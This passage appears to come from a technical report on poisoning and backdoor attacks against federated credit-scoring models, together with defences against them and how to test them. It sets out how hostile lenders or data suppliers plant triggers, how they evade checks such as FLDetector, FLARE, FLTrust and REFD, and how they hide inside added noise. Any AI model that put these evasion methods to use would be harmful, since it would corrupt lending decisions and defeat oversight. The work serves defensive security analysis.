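To favour a segment in a logistic regression, an attacker needs only a feature that identifies it. Suppose a taxi business owner has log-odds of default of z = −1.2, which gives a probability of default (PD) of 23%. If the attacker lowers the coefficient of the "taxi business" indicator by 2, her z falls to −3.2 and her PD to 3.9%.

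A single lender can do this most easily if the other lenders have no such borrowers. As in the seasonal-income example, norm clipping with a cap of 0.15 lets the lender move the coefficient by 0.015 per round, so it can lower the coefficient by 2 in about 133 rounds. The median blocks this attack, just as it kept the model from learning about seasonal income from the farmers' lender.

A backdoor is harder to build into a logistic regression. Suppose an attacker wants z to fall by 3 when an application combines a certain loan purpose, term and amount band. A logistic regression without combined features can only add separate contributions, for example −1 for each of the three. An applicant's PD of 23% then drops to 10% with one match, 3.9% with two and 1.5% with all three. If 10% of applicants choose that purpose, 5% the term and 2% the amount band, independently, about 16% match at least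 one of the three. The model would understate the risk of all these people, and their defaults would soon exceed the forecasts.

A neural network can confine the effect to the full combination. Let a, b and c be 1 if the application has the chosen purpose, term and amount, and 0 otherwise. One hidden unit can compute

max(0, a + b + c − 2)

This is 1 if all three match and 0 otherwise. With a weight of −3 on this unit, z falls by 3 for the attacker's associates and for about one other applicant in 10,000. A branch of a decision tree can do the same.

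### One attacker among ten participants

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) showed early on that a targeted attack needs only one hostile participant. In one of its settings, ten participants trained a neural network and all took part in every round, as lenders usually do. The attacker chose a single record and the wrong label it wanted the model to assign.

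The experiments used two datasets. One contains pictures of clothing, and the attacker wanted the model to label a sandal as a sneaker. The other, Adult Census, has over 40,000 records from the 1994 US census, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The attacker wanted it to classify one high earner as a low earner. This task resembles credit scoring because both use tabular personal data to predict one of two outcomes.

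In each round, the attacker trained the global model to predict the wrong label and multiplied the resulting change by ten. This method scales up only the malicious part of the attacker's update, while model replacement scales up the whole update. On the clothing pictures, the global model was highly confident in the wrong label after the third round and still classified other pictures accurately. The attack also worked on the census data.

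A server could have caught this first version in every round with either of two checks:

- It could test each update alone on validation data and compare the result with a model built from all the other updates.
- It could compare the distances between updates.

Bhagoji and colleagues then added both checks to the attacker's training objective. In the final version, the attacker alternated between training towards the wrong label and training to pass the checks, and escaped detection in almost every round. The researchers report that targeted poisoning also succeeded against Krum and the coordinate-wise median. Data poisoning failed, even when the attacker mislabelled about as many examples as a participant normally holds.

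Model validators often use explanation tools to see which inputs drove a decision. Bhagoji and colleagues applied several of these tools to their image model, and the explanations for the honest and poisoned versions looked almost identical.

However, an attacker who targets a single record must know the applicant's details before training ends. That suits an insider who wants a loan for a cousin better than a ring that recruits new borrowers every month. The attack also relied on a neural network's ability to treat one record differently from similar ones. Changing a scorecard to lower the cousin's PD would also lower the PDs of similar applicants.

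### A backdoor tested on loan data

The most direct evidence from loan data concerns vertical federation, where organisations hold different features for the same borrowers. One organisation, the active party, also knows who repaid, while the others, the passive parties, supply features. Each party's network turns its features into a short list of numbers called an embedding. The active party's top network combines the embeddings into a PD. During training, the active party sends the passive parties a gradient for every loan, which they use to adjust their networks.

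The passive parties must also supply an embedding for each new application. A hostile party can therefore plant a backdoor during training and trigger it later by altering its own data about an applicant, without any action by the applicant.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Adversarial Backdoor Attacks to Fool Vertical Federated Learning in Cloud-Edge Collaboration*, built such an attack around a lending platform that wants approvals for applicants with poor credit. Their trigger is one fixed set of changes that the attacker adds to its features for any applicant it chooses. The attacker doesn't know who defaulted, and it creates the trigger in a single pass through the training data:

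1. It adds the current trigger to its features for every loan in a batch and sends the embeddings. The true outcomes stay as they are.
2. The active party returns the gradients. Their size depends on the gap between the PD and the outcome. For a loan with a PD of 8%, the gap is 0.92 if the borrower defaulted and 0.08 if she repaid, so the loans with the largest gradients are probably defaults.
3. The attacker picks those loans and adjusts the trigger so that the model becomes more likely to class them as good.
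4. It uses the new trigger in the next batch, while the shared model continues to train on the altered data.

To make good borrowers look like defaulters, the attacker picks the loans with the smallest gradients instead.

The tests used two public datasets. The LendingClub data cover 107,864 loans from an American online lender, about 7% of which defaulted, and the attacker held 42 of the 83 features. The data from Zhongyuan Bank in China cover 10,000 loans, about 17% of which defaulted, and the attacker held 19 of the 37 features. The table shows how many borrowers the model misclassified, averaged over five runs.

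| Dataset and aim | Wrong class, no attack (%) | Wrong class, with trigger (%) | AUC, no attack | AUC of poisoned model on ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub, defaulters pass as good | 32.15 | 99.49 | 0.9624 | 0.9626 |
| LendingClub, good borrowers rated as defaulters | 0.04 | 99.25 | 0.9624 | 0.9628 |
| Zhongyuan, defaulters pass as good | 66.38 | 100 | 0.8577 | 0.8573 |
| Zhongyuan, good borrowers rated as defaulters | 6.45 | 89.69 | 0.8577 | 0.8574 |

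In their survey of attacks on financial AI, Zeng and colleagues summarise these results as a success rate above 90% with no loss of AUC. That is right for three of the four cases, but the fourth averaged just under 90%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across runs.

The success rates for defaulters overstate the trigger's effect, because the unpoisoned models already classed many defaulters as good. On the Zhongyuan data, the trigger raised the share of defaulters classed as good from about two thirds to all of them. An older attack, which the researchers ran for comparison, reached 99.24% on the same data but only 53.99% on LendingClub. These figures count classifications rather than approvals at a lender's own PD cutoff.

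The LendingClub model's AUC of 0.96 is unusually high for credit scoring, compared with 0.758 for the federated model in the Imperial College study. Some of the LendingClub model's features may record events after the lender granted the loan, in which case a lender couldn't use the model to decide on applications.

The trigger is also far from anything a borrower could imitate. Under Chen and colleagues' reported settings, it can change each of the attacker's features by up to about 7 units, or seven standard deviations if they standardised the features, as is usual for neural networks. They didn't try to make the trigger plausible, because in vertical federation nobody else sees the attacker's raw data.

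They also tested four defences. One adds noise to the gradients so that the attacker can't tell defaults from other loans. On LendingClub, it cut the share of triggered defaulters who passed as good to 12.57%, but the model then classed 43% of good borrowers with the trigger as defaulters. On Zhongyuan, 42.83% of the triggered defaulters still passed. Another defence is meant to separate clean features from corrupted ones, but 97.43% of the triggered LendingClub defaulters passed when it was used.

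### The claim that updates can trigger loan approvals

Zeng and colleagues also write that in federated credit-risk assessment, malicious updates can bias the global model to approve loans for targeted profiles. Their source is *BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023), a study of vertical federation that uses no credit data. Three of its four datasets contain photographs, and the fourth, Criteo, records clicks on online advertisements.

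In this attack, a passive party first uses a few labelled examples of its own (100 for Criteo) to guess the outcomes in the training data. It then alters some records of the class it wants the model to predict, so that their embeddings resemble those of records with the trigger. The top network learns to treat both kinds alike. On Criteo, the trigger set half of the party's numerical features to a value outside the usual range. When the party altered 10% of the target class's records, the trigger worked in 79% of cases, and accuracy on ordinary data fell from 71% to 67%. When it altered 1%, the trigger worked in 58% of cases.

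Naseri and colleagues reported that their attack, BadVFL, succeeded 85% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. In *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026), Zhao, Lu and colleagues tested nine attacks with the same networks and training settings, and BadVFL succeeded only 15.49% of the time on CIFAR-10. A different attack, also named BadVFL and introduced in *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* (2023), reached 57.19%. Zhao and colleagues attribute much of the gap from earlier results to the fact that earlier papers evaluated each attack under its own settings.

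This doesn't show that vertical credit models are safe. Zhao and colleagues used no loan data and didn't test the attack by Chen and colleagues. Their dataset most similar to credit data is NUS-WIDE, which they use as a table with two classes, and five of the nine attacks succeeded on it more than 90% of the time. A company that supplies data to a bank's credit model would probably know what the model predicts, although Zhao and colleagues argue that a passive party wouldn't. Chen and colleagues' attacker needs to know only that there are two outcomes and that one of them is rare.

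None of these experiments shows what a crafted update can do in a horizontal federation. A hostile lender in a horizontal federation has more control over training than a passive party in a vertical one, because it has the outcomes and all the features and can send any update. But it cannot control applications to other lenders, so the applicant must include the trigger in the application.

For horizontal federation, the survey by Zeng and colleagues cites a 2025 attack by Wang and others that spreads a trigger along the edges of objects in photographs. The attack succeeded 91.68% of the time on a photo collection, but loan records have no such edges. The survey also cites a 2024 paper by Patil and others on poisoning in federated credit scoring, but to support a point about relabelled loans, which is data poisoning. This evidence doesn't demonstrate the survey's claim about loan approvals,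 though the claim is plausible given Bhagoji and colleagues' result on census data and the success of model replacement on images.

### Attacks on fairness between groups

An attacker may also want to widen the gap between two groups, such as men and women, while overall accuracy stays high. Meerza and Liu (2024), in *EAB-FL*, give loan decisions as an example. Researchers commonly measure the gap in two ways:

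- **Demographic parity** compares the share of each group that receives the favourable decision, here approval.
- **Equal opportunity** makes the same comparison only among people who deserve the favourable decision, here those who would repay.

If a lender approves 90% of the men who would repay and 60% of the women who would, the equal-opportunity gap is 30 percentage points.

A smaller gap doesn't rule out an attack. In the taxi example, the honest model approved 20% of the segment and 71% of everyone else, a gap of 51 points. The attack raised the segment's rate to 90%, which reduced the gap to 19 points.

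Meerza and Liu's attack uses a crafted update and requires neither an accomplice nor knowledge of the aggregation rule. The attacker first trains honestly. It then estimates which of its records from the favoured group worsen predictions for the other group, and selects them. Next, it finds the neurons that contribute little to predictions for the favoured group and retrains only those neurons on the selected records. Predictions for the favoured group therefore stay accurate while those for the other group deteriorate. The researchers report that the attack worked on three datasets, even when the server used robust aggregation rules or methods for making the model fairer.

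*GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on both fairness and accuracy. Hostile participants swap the recorded group of each person in their training data, for example from female to male, and add random noise to their updates. Either every attacker does both, or some swap groups while others add noise. Li and colleagues report that even combinations of robust rules and fairness methods failed to protect the model.

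Their own defence, GuardFed, requires a small set of clean data at the server, which they extend with artificial records. The server trains a reference model on these data. It scores each update by its distance from the reference model and by the fairness of its predictions, and leaves out updates with low scores. They report that this preserved accuracy and fairness in their tests. The main difficulty for lenders would be the data, because the server needs a record of each person's group to measure fairness.

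Both attacks may be less effective against a scorecard. A logistic regression has no spare neurons for Meerza and Liu's method to retrain. Many lenders can't legally use sex or race as features, and swapping a field has no effect if neither the model nor a fairness method uses it. But an attacker could harm a group through features that correlate with membership, such as district or occupation, and a scorecard may have an indicator for each.

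### What limits an attacker

In a horizontal federation, every trigger has to pass through another lender's application process. The form rejects impossible values, so the Criteo trigger, whose values are outside the usual range, might never reach the model. Payslips and credit-bureau records largely fix an applicant's income and past arrears, which leaves the attacker with the fields an applicant can choose freely, mainly the loan's purpose, term and amount.

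Even the loan amount is hard to use as a precise trigger. Suppose an attacker wants a loan of exactly €7,430 to trigger the attack but one of €7,400 to have no effect. If loan amounts have a standard deviation of €5,000, the difference is 0.006 standard deviations. To change z by 3 over that distance, the model needs a slope of 500 per standard deviation, far steeper than honest training would produce. Many scorecards also group amounts into bands, and a model that receives only the band gets the same input for €7,430 and €7,400.

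A hostile data supplier in vertical federation avoids these checks because the bank receives only embeddings, but the bank can still look for unusual ones. Zhao and colleagues examined an attack that kept its altered embeddings within the largest values found in clean data, and a simple check against the 99th percentile still exposed them easily.

Retraining also weakens the backdoor, though slowly. Each fraudulent loan that defaults becomes a training example with a low predicted PD and a bad outcome, and such examples change the model most. But if lenders record a default only after 90 days of arrears, a fraud ring can take out all its loans in one week and disappear before the first default is recorded. A hostile lender that remains in the federation can also replant the backdoor in each training round.

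Experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that most backdoors fade once the attacker stops, and Vassilev and colleagues take the same view. In their survey, Zeng and colleagues say instead that a backdoor persists even after the attacker leaves the federation. Their claim holds once training stops, because a lender that uses a poisoned model unchanged for a year keeps the backdoor for that year.

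An attack is hardest to hide in a simple model. A validator can read all 20 coefficients of a scorecard and ask why the one for taxi businesses is so low. The answer may be hard to check if only one lender has lent to such businesses, because that lender supplied all the evidence.

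## Adding defences that look beyond one round of updates

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum use only the updates from the current round. A server can also keep earlier updates, hold its own loan data or have the lenders test each new model. These defences catch some crafted updates that pass the standard rules, but they need storage, data or trust that a consortium may lack. Most also stop working under secure aggregation.

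### Why memory helps against small repeated shifts

In the wide version of the twelve-lender example, three hostile lenders and one honest lender each sent an update of −0.10. The nine honest updates averaged 0.10, with a standard deviation of about 0.115. From that round alone, the server can't tell the honest lender from the three hostile ones.

If the spread comes from small batches of loans, a different honest lender will probably send the lowest value in the next round. Over 25 rounds, an honest lender's average error has a standard deviation of 0.115/√25, or about 0.023, while each hostile lender's average is still about 0.20 too low.

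Using past updates helps less when lenders differ for lasting reasons. The farmers' lender sends unusual updates in every round, and averaging them across rounds removes the noise but not the difference, so the lender looks more like an attacker.

### Momentum and centred clipping

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi turned this idea into a defence in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020). Each participant sends a running average of its updates, called momentum, instead of the latest one:

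mₖ(t) = β · mₖ(t−1) + (1 − β) · gₖ(t)

Here gₖ(t) is participant k's new update, and β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.9, the running average has 23% of the random variation of a single update. In the wide example, the three attackers can then reduce each step under the trimmed mean by about 0.015 instead of 0.067. They keep the coefficient about 0.15 below its best value instead of 0.67. For a borrower with a debt ratio one standard deviation above average, the PD is 20.6% instead of 13.4%, so lenders with a cutoff of 15% now refuse the loan.

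The server combines the running averages by centred clipping. It starts from the previous round's result v and limits how far each participant can pull away from it:

new v = v + (1/n) · Σₖ (mₖ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖mₖ − v‖)

The server limits each update's distance from the previous result to the radius τ, and the double bars denote length. If the previous result was 0.11 and τ is 0.05, the crafted update of −5.90 from one of the ten lenders counts as 0.06. The combined update is then 0.096, close to the honest value of 0.10.

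The server can repeat the calculation several times in a round. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* reports that accuracy hardly changed when the radius ranged from 0.1 to 1,000 and the number of repeats from one to five. Momentum combined with clipping consistently did better than the other rules in the paper's tests.

Attackers also know the previous result, because the server publishes each global model. In *Byzantines Can Also Learn from History* (2022), Özfatura and colleagues used this knowledge to design an attack that reduced the accuracy of image classifiers under centred clipping by up to 33%. Momentum also slows recovery. With β = 0.9, a crafted update remains in the sender's running average after the intruder has gone, and fades by only a tenth per round.

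### Comparing a lender with its own past

FLDetector, which Zaixi Zhang and colleagues published in 2022, uses memory to identify the attacker. The server predicts each participant's next update from its last one:

predicted gₖ(t) = gₖ(t−1) + H · (w(t) − w(t−1))

The matrix H describes how updates change when the global model changes, and the server estimates it from recent rounds. In the lenders' example, an honest update is a tenth of the remaining gap, so H is −0.1. A lender that sent 0.12 before the coefficient rose by 0.10 should now send about 0.11. The farmers' lender, which sent 0.40, should now send 0.39. If it does, it passes the check, no matter how far its update is from the other lenders' updates.

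The server averages each participant's prediction errors over several rounds. If the averages fall into two distinct groups, it removes the participants with the larger errors and restarts training. This worked well against attacks planned separately for each round, because their updates change erratically from one round to the next.

A patient attacker can send perfectly consistent updates. In the earlier clipping example, one lender sent −0.15 in every round until the coefficient stopped moving. From then on, each lender's predicted update is its previous update, so the attacker's prediction error is zero. PoisonedFL should be hard to detect for a similar reason, because it keeps the same direction throughout training.

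Reputation systems combine several such checks into one score. In Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, the server rates each participant on three things:

- **Consistency** is the cosine similarity between the new update and the participant's own past updates. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.
- **Statistical fit** measures how far the update lies from the current round's average, with each parameter scaled by its own spread.
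- **Behaviour** covers how regularly the participant takes part and how steady its response times are.

Every participant starts with a reputation of 0.5. The server gives full weight to participants above a threshold, gives partial weight to those between half the threshold and the threshold, and excludes the rest. A participant loses reputation faster than it regains it. Partial weighting suits lending because a lender with unusual borrowers can keep some influence.

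Younesi and colleagues tested FLARE on three image datasets with 100 participants, of whom 5% to 30% were hostile. They report that it was up to 16% more robust than earlier defences. One of their test attacks mixes an honest update with artificial values and a small, persistent drift. They designed that attack themselves, so the test is weak evidence of how FLARE would perform against an opponent who has studied it.

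A lender that attacks from the first round has a consistent history, so comparing its updates with its earlier ones may not expose it. If a good round adds 0.01 to a lender's reputation and a bad one subtracts 0.05, the lender can attack in one round out of six without lowering its reputation overall. FLARE multiplies reputation by the reported number of records, so a lender can still gain weight by overstating its loan count. The published formula lowers the threshold when suspicious updates become more common, which weakens the check during an attack.

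### Comparing updates with the server's own loans

Past updates come from the participants themselves, so a server that relies on them has no independent evidence. FLTrust, which Xiaoyu Cao and colleagues introduced in 2021, requires the server to hold a small set of trusted records. In each round:

1. The server trains the global model on its own records to get a reference update g₀.
2. It gives each participant a trust score, TSₖ = max(0, cos(gₖ, g₀)), where cos(gₖ, g₀) = (gₖ · g₀) / (‖gₖ‖ ‖g₀‖).
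3. It rescales every update to the length of g₀.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

Suppose the reference update raises the coefficients for debt ratio and missed payments by 0.10 each. If a lender sends −5.90 and 0.10, its update has a cosine similarity of −0.70 with the reference and gets no weight. A more careful attacker sends 0.20 and −0.10. That update has a cosine similarity of 0.32, so it gets about a third of the weight of an honest lender's update.

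If nine honest lenders all have trust scores near 1, a single attacker can push the combined update sideways by at most about 5% of the reference update's length. Sending a longer update doesn't help the attacker, because updates are rescaled, and neither does reporting a false loan count.

Everything depends on how good the reference update is. For a scorecard with 20 standardised, uncorrelated coefficients and a default rate of 8%, it is possible to estimate its cosine with the right direction:

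| Reference loans | Each coefficient 0.3 from its best value | Each coefficient 0.05 from its best value |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| 5,500 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

A small reference set is therefore useful early in training but unreliable near the end. With 500 reference loans, even an honest lender with 5,500 loans of its own would score only about 0.2 late in training.

The Sine attack of 2024 exploits similarity checks of this kind by aligning its changes with the direction of honest updates. These checks still leave the attacker much freedom, because an update with a cosine of 0.2 can have 98% of its length at right angles to the reference update, in any direction the attacker chooses, and receive the same trust score as the honest lender's.

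Older attacks can also get past FLTrust. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on CIFAR-10 with 20 participants, two of them hostile. Accuracy was 80.6% without an attack, 56.5% under Baruch and colleagues' small-shift attack and 53.4% under Min-Max. On handwritten digits, the same attacks lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Who could supply representative loans

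A credit bureau is the most natural source, since it holds repayment records from many lenders. Turkey's KKB, which will coordinate a federated fraud model, is one such bureau. But a bureau may lack features from the application form, such as income or the purpose of the loan, and it needs a legal basis for the new use.

Ten lenders could instead contribute 500 loans each to create a reference set of 5,000. This requires sharing some customer records, which federated learning is meant to avoid. A hostile lender could also poison its own tenth of the set, although an outside auditor could check 500 loans against bank statements more easily than 10,000. Public loan data avoid the privacy problem, but they describe other borrowers, often in another country and years earlier.

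All these sources lack outcomes for applicants whom every lender refused. They may also lack rare types of borrower. If no reference loan has seasonal income, g₀ is zero for that coefficient. An update from the farmers' lender that changes only this coefficient then has a cosine of 0 with g₀, so FLTrust ignores it.

In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) reject reference data for similar reasons. They argue that the server can rarely know how participants' data are distributed, and that holding reference data may breach privacy. The first objection is weaker for banks than for phones because banks can use a credit bureau. But whoever supplies the reference loans gains great influence over the model, so the threat model should include them.

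### Testing each local model on reference loans

A server with labelled loans can also run each participant's model on them. *Fabricated Flips* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduces REFD, a defence that does this, along with attacks that need no training data. The attacker creates artificial images that confuse the global model, trains on them and sends the result. An intruder without access to a lender's loan book might work this way.

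REFD computes two values for participant k. The balance value Bₖ is 1 divided by the standard deviation of the number of reference records that the model assigns to each class, or 1 if that deviation is zero. The confidence value Vₖ is the average probability the model gives to its chosen class. The score combines them:

D = (1 + α²) · BₖVₖ / (α²Bₖ + Vₖ)

With α = 1, both values have the same formal weight. The server drops the updates with the lowest scores.

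When 20% of participants were hostile and participants' data differed widely, REFD kept accuracy on clothing images above 70% under the data-free attacks, compared with about 40% for Bulyan. A reference set of 1,000 images worked about as well as one of 10,000. REFD did worse than other defences against Min-Max, and Huang and colleagues recommend combining it with those defences.

REFD as published would be dangerous for credit scoring. It needs a reference set with the same number of records in each class, such as 500 defaulted and 500 repaid loans. An honest model trained at a default rate of 8% gives few borrowers a PD above 50%. If it classes 20 of the 1,000 as defaulters, the standard deviation of the two predicted class counts is 480 and D is about 0.004. A crafted update that inflates every PD until 500 borrowers exceed 50% would have a balance value of 1 and a D of about 0.8. REFD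 would keep the crafted update and might drop the honest ones.

Lenders could avoid this by comparing PDs with known default rates on a reference set that has the usual mix of good and bad loans. That would also expose the attack on the intercept, which leaves the AUC unchanged.

### Strengthening the existing rules

Minghong Fang, who led the 2019 work on the optimised attack, and his colleagues propose FoundationFL, a method that needs neither history nor reference data. They now argue that a simple addition can make the trimmed mean and the median strong enough.

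The server first finds the highest and lowest value sent for each parameter, which gives two extreme lists, g_max and g_min. It then scores each update:

sₖ = min(‖gₖ − g_max‖, ‖gₖ − g_min‖)

The defence takes the update with the highest score, the one farthest from both extremes, and adds n/2 copies of it to the n real updates. It then applies the trimmed mean or median to the enlarged set. The paper says in one place that a high score suggests malice, but its formula and algorithm both select the update with the highest score.

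In the wide twelve-lender example, the server adds six copies of 0.10. The trimmed mean rises from 0.033 to 0.067, which halves the damage.

The test most relevant to a scorecard used logistic regression to recognise six physical activities from phone sensors. It had 30 participants, six of them hostile, and 561 features. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Rule | No attack | Optimised | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
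|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 5 | 38 | 14 | 17 |
| Trimmed mean | 7 | 26 | 16 | 16 |
| Trimmed mean with copies | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Median | 7 | 16 | 17 | 15 |
| Median with copies | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

On handwritten digits with 100 participants, the error stayed at or below 12% when 45% of the participants were hostile. When 50% were hostile, the error rose to 64% for the trimmed mean and 27% for the median under an attack designed for Krum.

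These results are strong, but the copies add no new information, and an attacker can influence which updates are copied by setting the extremes. In the narrow twelve-lender example, three updates of −5.90 make the lowest honest value, 0.08, the farthest from both extremes. The trimmed mean is then 0.087 with the copies and 0.093 without them.

Copying a crafted update would be worse. With three attackers among twelve lenders, nine of the server's 18 values would then be hostile, and no rule can withstand that. Whenever a quarter or more of the participants are hostile, copying a crafted update makes at least half the values hostile. Fang and colleagues found that a model trained on the selected update alone had an error of 91% under two of their attacks, so the selection is not safe by itself.

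The security argument also has two gaps. The proof assumes that the server creates the extra updates from clean data, but the actual method has no clean data. The researchers also assume that the attacker can't know the copies, although the attacker in the paper's threat model knows every honest update and the aggregation rule, and could work out the copies from the published formula. None of the attacks they call adaptive was designed to influence the selection.

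### Relying on a few trusted lenders

Zhang and colleagues published EnCAgg in May 2026 for cases in which hostile participants may be the majority in some rounds and behave honestly in others. The server must know at least two participants that are certainly honest. It then works as follows:

1. It finds the two directions in which the updates differ most and plots every update as a point on that plane.
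2. It uses the distance between two of the trusted participants as a radius and groups points that lie close together.
3. It keeps the group that contains or lies nearest to the trusted participants, together with isolated points.
4. A small neural network adds artificial points at the edge of the trusted group, to connect honest outliers to it.
5. The server groups the points again, discards the artificial ones and averages the remaining full updates with equal weight.

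On CIFAR-10, EnCAgg kept accuracy above 80% under the small-shift and Min-Max attacks, whether 10% or 60% of the 20 participants were hostile. At 60%, FLTrust's accuracy fell to about 20%. The proof that no rule can withstand a hostile majority doesn't apply here, because the server can already identify two honest participants.

The neural network contributes little. In a test on news recommendations, removing it lowered the performance measures by about 0.1 points, while removing the projection onto a plane lowered them by about 0.7. A consortium could leave out the network and have a simpler system to validate.

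The projection is the weak spot, because the server groups updates using only two directions but averages them in every direction. For a scorecard with 20 coefficients, that leaves 18 directions unchecked. Zhang and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that stays near the honest group in the two checked directions and deviates in the others. EnCAgg reached 97.5% accuracy with 10% of participants hostile and 94.7% with 60%, while the other methods fell to 76% or less at 60%. However, the attack barely hurt any method at 10%, so the test provides little evidence about how well EnCAgg handles a single strong attacker.

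In a group of ten lenders, it may be impossible to name two that are certainly honest. It is impossible under a threat model in which any lender may have a dishonest insider or an intruder, and the trusted lenders would become the best targets for a break-in. If both trusted lenders are urban card issuers with similar customers, the radius will also be small, and the server may exclude the farmers' lender.

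### Letting lenders test each new model

The lenders have the representative loans that the server lacks. Before the server adopts a new global model, it can send the candidate to all the lenders, which test it on recent loans they kept out of training. They need to send back only a vote or a few measurements. BaFFLe, a system that Andreina and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses such votes to detect backdoors.

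Hostile lenders can vote too, so suppose that up to f lenders may lie and that the server rejects a candidate model if at least q lenders object. To prevent liars from blocking every good model, q must be larger than f. If all the liars approve a bad model, at least q honest lenders must notice the damage to stop it. With ten lenders and f = 2, the smallest safe q is 3.

If an attack harms only the farmers' lender, only that lender has an honest objection, so the candidate passes. The median of the lenders' reported changes in AUC stays within the range of honest reports when up to four of ten lenders lie, but relying on it also means ignoring a minority with a real complaint. A better procedure is to pause when any lender objects and have an independent party examine that lender's loans. Repeated false alarms would then have consequences for the lender raising them.

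Validation can also fail when every lender reports its results honestly. In the wide twelve-lender example, the poisoned coefficient stops well short of its best value, but the model improves or stays the same in every round, so a lender that only checks whether the candidate is worse than the last model will never object. The lender needs a stronger baseline, such as a model trained on its own loans.

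### What secure aggregation and added noise hide

Secure aggregation hides individual updates with random numbers that cancel in the sum. Suppose lenders A, B and C have updates of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.08. A and B agree on the secret number 7, A and C on 3, and B and C on 5. In each pair, one lender adds the number and the other subtracts it:

- A sends 0.10 + 7 + 3 = 10.10.
- B sends 0.12 − 7 + 5 = −1.88.
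- C sends 0.08 − 3 − 5 = −7.92.

The server adds these up and gets 0.30, the correct total. If C replaces 0.08 with −5.90, the total becomes −5.68. The server can detect that something is wrong but can't identify who caused it.

FLDetector, FLARE, FLTrust, REFD, FoundationFL and EnCAgg need the individual updates, so none works with ordinary secure aggregation. Lenders can still compute their own momentum and test the combined model. A larger consortium could also use secure aggregation within groups and take the median of the group averages. Thirty lenders in ten groups of three could withstand attackers in up to four groups, but the server could trace an attack only to a group.

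Whether lenders need to hide their updates depends on what an update reveals. A logistic regression step on a single loan is a multiple of the borrower's features, so it can expose the borrower's data. A step on 5,500 loans contains only 20 numbers, each summed over all the loans. These sums may reveal commercially sensitive facts, such as a higher default rate than the model predicted, but they reveal much less about any one borrower. For a scorecard, letting an independent server see the updates under a strict contract may therefore be better than hiding them, though updates to a large neural network leak more.

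Differential privacy protects individual borrowers by adding random noise. In the version Younesi and colleagues use, each participant limits its update to a maximum length C and adds noise with standard deviation Cσ to every parameter, where σ sets the level of privacy. The server calculates reputations from these noisy updates.

Noise widens the range in which a crafted update can go undetected. In the narrow twelve-lender example, the attackers hold the coefficient only 0.07 below its best value. If every lender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, the same attack can hold it about 0.58 below that value. For the borrower with a debt ratio one standard deviation above average, the PD falls from 22.0% to 14.4%, so lenders with a 15% cutoff approve the loan.

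DP-Poison, an attack published in 2025, hides crafted updates in this noise. In a single round, the server can't distinguish a deliberate deviation from a random one. Comparing each lender's updates across rounds helps here as well. A lender that shifts its update by −0.10 in every round looks normal in any one of them, but averaging over 25 rounds reduces the standard deviation of the honest noise to 0.02, so the shift stands out. If the lenders trust the server, it can instead add the noise after checking and combining the updates.

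### Proofs that an update is small

Zero-knowledge proofs can restore a limit on update size under secure aggregation. They let a participant convince the server that a hidden number meets a condition without revealing the number. In RoFL, a system that Lycklama and colleagues published in 2023, each participant first commits to its update, which fixes the values without disclosing them. It then proves that the update's length is at most C and that the masked update it sends contains the same values. The server rejects any update without a valid proof.

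This prevents a hostile lender from skipping norm clipping. For ten lenders training a scorecard, the overhead should be modest, since each proof covers only about 20 numbers.

A proof that an update stays within the cap doesn't show that the lender trained on anything, that its loans exist or that the update points in a useful direction. The attacker in the earlier clipping example sends −0.15 in every round, so it can prove that its updates stay within a cap of 0.15. One such attacker among ten lenders holds the coefficient 0.17 below its best value, and two hold it 0.375 below.

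A cap on total length also lets an attacker concentrate the whole allowed change on one coefficient. If an honest update changes each of 20 coefficients by 0.10, its length is 0.45, so the cap must be at least that high. An attacker can then change a single coefficient by 0.45 and hold it 0.5 below its best value. Separate limits for each coefficient, which proofs can also enforce, would prevent this.

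More elaborate proofs could show that an update results from a given training procedure on a fixed set of records. Those records could still be false, so the lenders would need an auditor or a bureau to check them.

### Matching defences to a consortium

The table applies when the model is a scorecard and fewer than half of the lenders are hostile. In every case, the lenders should test the global model against models of their own.

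| Lenders | Trusted reference loans | Secure aggregation | Suitable defences | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | No | No | Median with momentum; an independent check of any objection | Little evidence for telling an attacker from an unusual lender |
| 3 to 5 | Yes | No | Median with momentum; comparison of each update with the reference loans | Borrowers missing from the reference loans |
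| About 10 | No | No | Trimmed mean with momentum; records of each lender's past updates | Steady shifts that resemble lasting differences |
| About 10 | Yes | No | The same, plus FLTrust-style scores early in training and PD checks on reference loans | Influence of whoever supplies the loans |
| About 10 | No | Yes | Proofs with a limit for each coefficient; votes on each new model | Small shifts that the server can't trace |
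| About 10 | Yes | Yes | The same, plus tests of the combined model on reference loans | Small shifts that the server can't trace |
| 30 or more | No | No | Trimmed mean with momentum; FLDetector or reputation scores; FoundationFL after tests against attacks on its selection step | Patient attackers with a consistent history |
| 30 or more | Yes or no | Yes | Secure aggregation within groups and a median across them; proofs with a limit for each coefficient | Attacks traceable only to a group |

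## Testing a federated credit-risk model for poisoning

Lenders can test how well their defences work by attacking a simulated copy of their federation. One computer runs the server and all the simulated lenders, with the same model, aggregation rule and training settings as the real system. The testers choose which lenders are hostile. They also train the copy without an attack to learn what the model should have been, which nobody knows in a live federation.

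The test has seven steps:

1. Divide a set of past loans among the simulated lenders, with realistic sizes and default rates, and keep some loans back for testing.
2. Train the global model without an attack, and train a separate model for each lender on its own loans.
3. Write down the pass marks, which are the largest losses the lenders will accept on each measure.
4. Run crude, in-range, multi-round, targeted and defence-aware attacks.
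5. Vary the number of hostile lenders, and which lenders they are.
6. Repeat every run with several random seeds, which set the random choices in the split and the training.
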